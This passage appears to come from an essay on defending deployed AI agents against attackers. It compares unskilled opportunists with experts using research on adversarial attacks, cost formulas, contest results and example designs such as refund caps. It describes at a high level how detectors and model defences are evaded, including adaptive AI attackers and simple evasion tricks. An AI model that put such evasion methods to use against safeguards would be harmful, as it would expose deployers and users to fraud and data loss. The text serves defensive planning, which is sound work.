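2. They respond to effort and reward.
3. Deployers can afford design choices that change the effort and reward.
4. Harm that moves to other victims doesn't cancel the gain.
5. Losses to experts are rare, or something limits how large they can be.

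The first four are reasons to defend against opportunists. Only the last is a reason to pay less attention to experts, and a deployer whose agent can do serious damage can't assume it's true.

### Most attackers are unskilled

Scans of the public web found mostly pranks and copied text, and research on older machine-learning systems also suggests that sophisticated attacks are uncommon. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares the attacks that academics study with those that companies see. Academics often assume that attackers use gradients, which are calculations of which small changes to an input would most affect a model's answer. But when the team searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures, they found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

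Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a commercial system for detecting phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system referred 9,174 pages to human analysts because it could not classify them confidently. The researchers looked through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the model. The tricks were simple, such as blurring a logo (23 pages), cropping it (20) or leaving out the company's name (16). The researchers found no sign that anyone had computed gradients, although a computed change can look the same as a lucky guess. In the slides for a 2023 talk, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

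The sample has a more serious weakness, because it included only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If a skilled attacker had made the detector misclassify a page with high confidence, the analysts would never have seen it. Clumsy attacks are easier to notice in most settings, so records of known attacks make experts look rarer than they are. Suppose 2,000 people attack a company's agents, including 100 experts, and staff notice half of the clumsy attacks but only 5% of the expert ones. They will see 950 clumsy attacks and five expert ones, so experts will seem to be about 0.5% of attackers instead of 5%.

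Even so, 95% of the attackers in this example are unskilled. If experts made up half of all attackers, staff would have to miss more than 99.7% of the experts' attacks to produce only those five sightings. That could happen with spies who copy data and leave quietly. It is less plausible for thieves, because a company eventually notices missing money even if it never noticed the attack. Victims also tend to overstate attackers' skill, as TalkTalk did when it called teenagers' use of an old method sophisticated.

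A deployer can reduce the bias by checking randomly chosen sessions instead of only suspicious ones. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris) recommends such audits because they give an upper bound on the attack rate. If staff carefully examine 300 random sessions and find no attacks, the deployer can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of sessions. But an audit of this size would almost certainly miss a single expert intrusion among 100,000 sessions.

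### Attackers respond to effort and reward

Attackers who want money have little reason to use a harder method when an easier one works. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why his team should prioritise gradient-based attacks when so many other, more common attacks already got past detection.

The need to make a profit can also make attackers easier to catch. A single spam post on Facebook earns almost nothing, so a spammer has to publish a huge number, usually with automated software, and this activity looks very different from ordinary use. A spammer could avoid detection by posting rarely and imitating an ordinary user, but Apruzzese and colleagues point out that this would take more work than the posts are worth.

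However, computers can do much of the work that once put people off. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) replies to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that an attacker who doesn't use gradients could instead make random changes and keep whichever ones work best. The 2025 paper assumes that attackers would do this and doesn't show that any have, but AI systems that revise their own attacks make this approach much more plausible against agents than it was against older models.

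A 2021 contest shows how poorly the number of tries reflects human effort. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, using as few queries as possible. Four teams got every page past every detector:

| Place | Queries | Last submission | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 42 | Two people with extensive knowledge of web pages |
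| 2nd | 343 | Day 41 | Unknown |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 12 | One person |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 42 | Probably automated, with little human work |

A deployer who finds 9,982 failed attempts in the logs may be dealing with someone who started a program and left it running. Limiting the number of tries might therefore stop this attacker without exhausting their patience.

Limiting the number of attempts can slow down experts too, unless they can practise elsewhere. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on Microsoft systems with millions of users. The team had full access to those systems, yet found that attackers seldom succeed on their first attempt, even when they know every component. The team recommends that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs.

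The premise is least reliable for attackers who want revenge or amusement, but limiting what an agent can do still protects the deployer from them.

### Deployers can afford the changes

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should change the system around a model before paying for a more resistant model. Training a model to resist attacks costs money and can make it worse at its ordinary job. They compare the two costs with a formula in which:

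- *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy
- *z* is how much accuracy the resistant model gives up
- *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks

They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the resistant model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. If all mistakes cost the same, and training is free, the two models do equally well when:

*z* = *A* × *p*

If baseline accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the resistant model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Below 94.05%, its extra everyday mistakes do more harm than the attacks it prevents would have done.

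This result depends heavily on the assumption that all mistakes cost the same. If a mistake caused by an attack costs *cₐ* and an ordinary one costs *cₙ*, the break-even point becomes:

*cₐp*(*A* − *z*) = *cₙ*(1 − *p*)*z*

If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the resistant model is worth having even if it is almost 48 percentage points less accurate. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ this much. An honest customer who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, while a fraudster will have moved it abroad. Attacks on an agent that can send payments are much more like the second case.

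Their analysis concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "fraud" and "not fraud", and was first published in 2023, before today's agents. Some of the drawbacks it considers have since shrunk. For example, MetaSecAlign completed more ordinary tasks than the model it was based on, so a deployer may not have to choose between resistance to attacks and usefulness.

The advice to look outside the model has held up better. Raff and colleagues describe fraudsters who used stolen photographs and AI-generated video to fool facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million. Better facial recognition might have helped, but they suggest registering people in person and giving each one a cryptographic key, which nobody can forge by improving a video.

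*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that resource-intensive defences against gradient-based attacks aren't worthwhile in network intrusion detection, because real attackers can't see inside the model and the system isn't built for outsiders to query. But a shop's refund agent has to answer strangers, so its deployer can't count on the same protection.

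Attacks that take little skill aren't always easy to stop. Evtimov and colleagues found unsophisticated attacks more likely than the ones academics usually study and "just as hard to defend against". In a 2020 contest, the best malware detector, which included a layer designed to catch attackers who kept querying it, stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. But the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector with a simple disguise that was already well known.

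An anonymous reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper raised a different problem. The reviewer thought it reasonable to design a defence against attackers who can only send queries, but not one that depends on attackers not knowing how it works. Apruzzese and colleagues replied that attackers with incomplete knowledge are common in practice, so defences against them are worth having even if they wouldn't stop someone who knew everything.

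Both points apply to agents, but they lead to different uses of a defence. A filter that depends on a secret list of phrases may stop hundreds of petty frauds before anyone works out the list, but relying on it to protect a company's main database would be reckless. A spending cap doesn't depend on secrecy, because an attacker who knows the exact limit still can't exceed it.

### Displaced harm doesn't cancel the gain

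In most of the crime research, displacement of crime to other targets cancelled only part of the benefit of prevention. Displacement may be worse with agents because a blocked fraudster can find another shop in minutes. A deployer can choose measures that also reduce harm elsewhere, such as asking a supplier to cap refunds for all its customers.

Counting the attacks that move to other targets also doesn't show how much harm moves with them. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that if a company refuses to pay a ransom, the criminal earns nothing, but the company still has to repair its systems. An attack that moves from a company with good backups to one without any could therefore do much more damage for the same reward.

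Attackers who can't get into one company can try another, which is a reason to coordinate defences but not much of a reason to put experts first. Experts can move on too, so this displacement reduces the social value of stopping them as well as opportunists.

### Losses to experts are rare or bounded

A rare attack can account for most of a deployer's expected losses. For example, opportunists might attack a hypothetical company's agent 1,000 times a year, with a 2% chance each year that one expert attacks it.

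| Attacker | Attacks in a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | 1,000 | 1% | $200 | $2,000 |
| Expert, with no limit on losses | 2% chance of one | 80% | $2 million | $32,000 |
| Expert, with losses limited to $20,000 | 2% chance of one | 80% | $20,000 | $320 |

Without a limit, the expert accounts for 16 times as much expected loss as all the opportunists together. Yet the company would suffer about ten small frauds every year and have an 85% chance of going ten years without losing anything to an expert, so managers who set the budget from past incidents would probably spend all of it on refund fraud.

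The company also can't dismiss the expert by arguing that 2% is too high. The chance of an expert attack would have to be 0.125% a year, or one in 800, for the expected loss to match the opportunists' $2,000. No company has nearly enough records to tell a one-in-800 risk from a one-in-50 risk.

Limiting the loss makes this guess much less important. With a $20,000 limit, the chance of an expert attack would have to reach 12.5% a year before experts cost as much as opportunists. Even if an expert attacked every year, the expected loss would be $16,000, half what the company faced at the start.

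The example also shows why a deployer should judge a defence by its effect on both groups. Suppose a filter stops 90% of the opportunists' successful attacks and reduces the expert's success rate from 80% to 70%. Without a limit on losses, the filter saves $1,800 a year on opportunists and $4,000 on experts, although most people would describe it as a defence against opportunists. The $20,000 limit saves $31,680 a year but doesn't reduce losses from the $200 frauds.

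Once the limit is in place, opportunists account for 86% of the remaining $2,320, so it makes sense to concentrate on them. A deployer should therefore first limit what an expert could take and then treat opportunists as the main case. Starting with opportunists because experts seem rare leaves the $32,000 in place.

Average losses can still be a poor guide for a company that couldn't survive the larger loss. If it has $500,000 in the bank, a 1.6% yearly chance of losing $2 million is a 1.6% yearly chance of bankruptcy, which is much worse than a predictable bill for $32,000. Other losses, such as the publication of patients' medical records, are hard to cap or even to price. The deployer can then limit how many records the agent can open, or give it no access.

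Attacks that are rare now can also become more common. Raff and colleagues make exceptions to their advice for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, because these attract attackers with more money or offer them larger rewards. They also warn that if a company improves only its ordinary security, fooling the model will eventually become the easiest way in. Stopping opportunists could therefore push the remaining attackers towards the model, which the company neglected.

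### The case for assuming a capable attacker

Security researchers traditionally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works and has plenty of resources. Nasr and colleagues trace this assumption to an 1883 work by Auguste Kerckhoffs. They argue that a defence isn't secure in any strong sense if someone could beat it by renting ordinary computers for a day.

Researchers have good reason to test defences strictly, because weaker tests have repeatedly misled them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misjudge them. All nine had been accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and the paper got around seven. Some had looked strong because they disrupted the usual gradient calculation, but the models were still vulnerable. Seven years later, Nasr and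 colleagues got around most of the language-model defences they tested.

Tests of agents can create the same false confidence if they stop too soon. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an AI attacker sees how the agent responds and changes its approach in the next round. When they scored only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0% and 1%, but that figure doesn't measure how well the agent resists an attacker who tries again.

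*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is less reassuring about agents than about phishing detectors. Nasr and colleagues found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, and they generally recommend methods that work directly with text. They add that skilled people often do better than automated tools. Since even an expert can attack an agent without gradients, the absence of gradients from real attacks isn't evidence that the attackers are unskilled.

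Expert testing is useful even to a deployer who cares only about opportunists, because they may be copying an expert's new attack within days.

Nobody has the resources to apply the traditional rule everywhere. Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that the rule confuses what is sufficient with what is necessary. Blocking every possible attack would keep someone safe, but most people stay safe without doing so because there are too few attackers to target everyone. With two billion internet users (the article's figure), even two million attackers would have 1,000 users each. If blocking every attack were necessary, every partial measure would be worthless, and a company would have no basis for choosing one over another.

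Herley argues that everyone should defend against attacks that reach millions of people cheaply, and that any savings should come from defending less against attacks that need work on each victim. But he accepts that the old rule of defending against every attack would apply again if attacks cost nothing, and AI has made some attacks on agents much cheaper than the ones he had in mind.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, offer evidence for both sides. They surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry and compared the answers with the assumptions behind six much-studied kinds of attack. Researchers were often "too generous" to the attacker, for instance in how many queries or how much control over training data they assumed. Yet each kind of attack was possible in some of the systems respondents described.

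The survey asked about access, which a deployer can determine more easily than an attacker's skill. Companies generally either let outsiders query a model and see its answers or gave them no access. A deployer can find out exactly who can send text to its agent and what the agent can do in response. It can then assume that an attacker is skilled without also assuming that they have passwords or internal access.

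The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but think it reasonable for companies with limited budgets to start with common threats. Expert tests show what a defence can withstand, while the frequency and cost of attacks show how much it is worth spending. A deployer needs evidence from expert tests before relying on a defence to prevent a disastrous loss, but much less evidence before using it to reduce the number of $200 frauds.

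### Three policies compared

A deployer could put opportunists first, spending on defences against common attacks and dealing with experts only if money remains. It could put experts first and expect the defences that stop them to stop everyone else. Or it could set a separate requirement for each group, limiting how often simple attacks succeed and how much anyone could take after gaining complete control of the agent.

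| Agent | Opportunists first | Experts first | Separate requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant that issues refunds | Works well if software already caps refunds and blocks access to other customers' records | Testing may cost more than the shop could lose | Cap total losses, then concentrate on common tricks |
| Personal email agent | Stops most copied text but leaves years of private messages exposed | Much safer, but the owner may have to approve nearly everything | Hide the most sensitive messages and restrict recipients, then use a resistant model for the rest |
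| Agent with access to critical systems | Leaves a rare but possibly disastrous loss | The right priority, but testers may overlook weak passwords and other simple mistakes | Require expert testing, firm limits and basic security checks |

Separate requirements are also easier to test than they sound. A shop might allow at most ten successful frauds a month and $500 of refunds a day. Testers could check the first limit by trying copied attacks and simple rewordings of them. For the second, the shop could let them operate the agent's tools directly and see how much they could take, without having to fool the model.

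For a single shop, putting opportunists first and setting separate requirements lead to nearly the same design. With a $500 daily cap and a weekly check of the totals, the shop can lose at most $3,500 in refunds before someone notices, so a $50,000 expert test would be hard to justify. The test is easier to justify for a supplier whose agent serves 5,000 such shops, because one working attack could cost the shops a combined $17.5 million in a week, while the test would cost the supplier $10 per shop.

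The email agent is the hardest of the three because nobody can reliably limit the harm from embarrassment or blackmail. How much protection it needs depends on the owner's circumstances. A student might reasonably accept a resistant model and a short list of approved recipients. A journalist with confidential sources should keep those conversations in an account the agent can't open, even if this makes the agent less useful.

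Most owners could hide bank messages and password-reset links from the agent with little inconvenience. They would have to open those messages themselves, which is much less work than approving every reply. Reset links need particular care because someone who can read them may be able to take over other accounts.

An agent that manages a hospital's servers should be designed to withstand expert attackers. Testers should know how the defences work and attack the whole system, because Evtimov and colleagues found that weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined several models' answers. Software outside the agent should restrict which changes it can make, and the hospital should keep backups that the agent can't reach.

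Putting experts first doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the simple things. Raff and colleagues describe a facial-recognition company that exposed its code and training data to anyone on the internet by misconfiguring a web service. A more resistant model wouldn't have prevented that. So in addition to a team of expert testers, the hospital needs someone to check logins, exposed control panels and overdue updates.

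If the hospital still can't limit the worst possible loss to one it could recover from, it should have the agent only suggest changes and an engineer make them. That would be slower, and the engineer would have to examine each suggestion properly, since an attacker who controls the agent can make a harmful change look routine.
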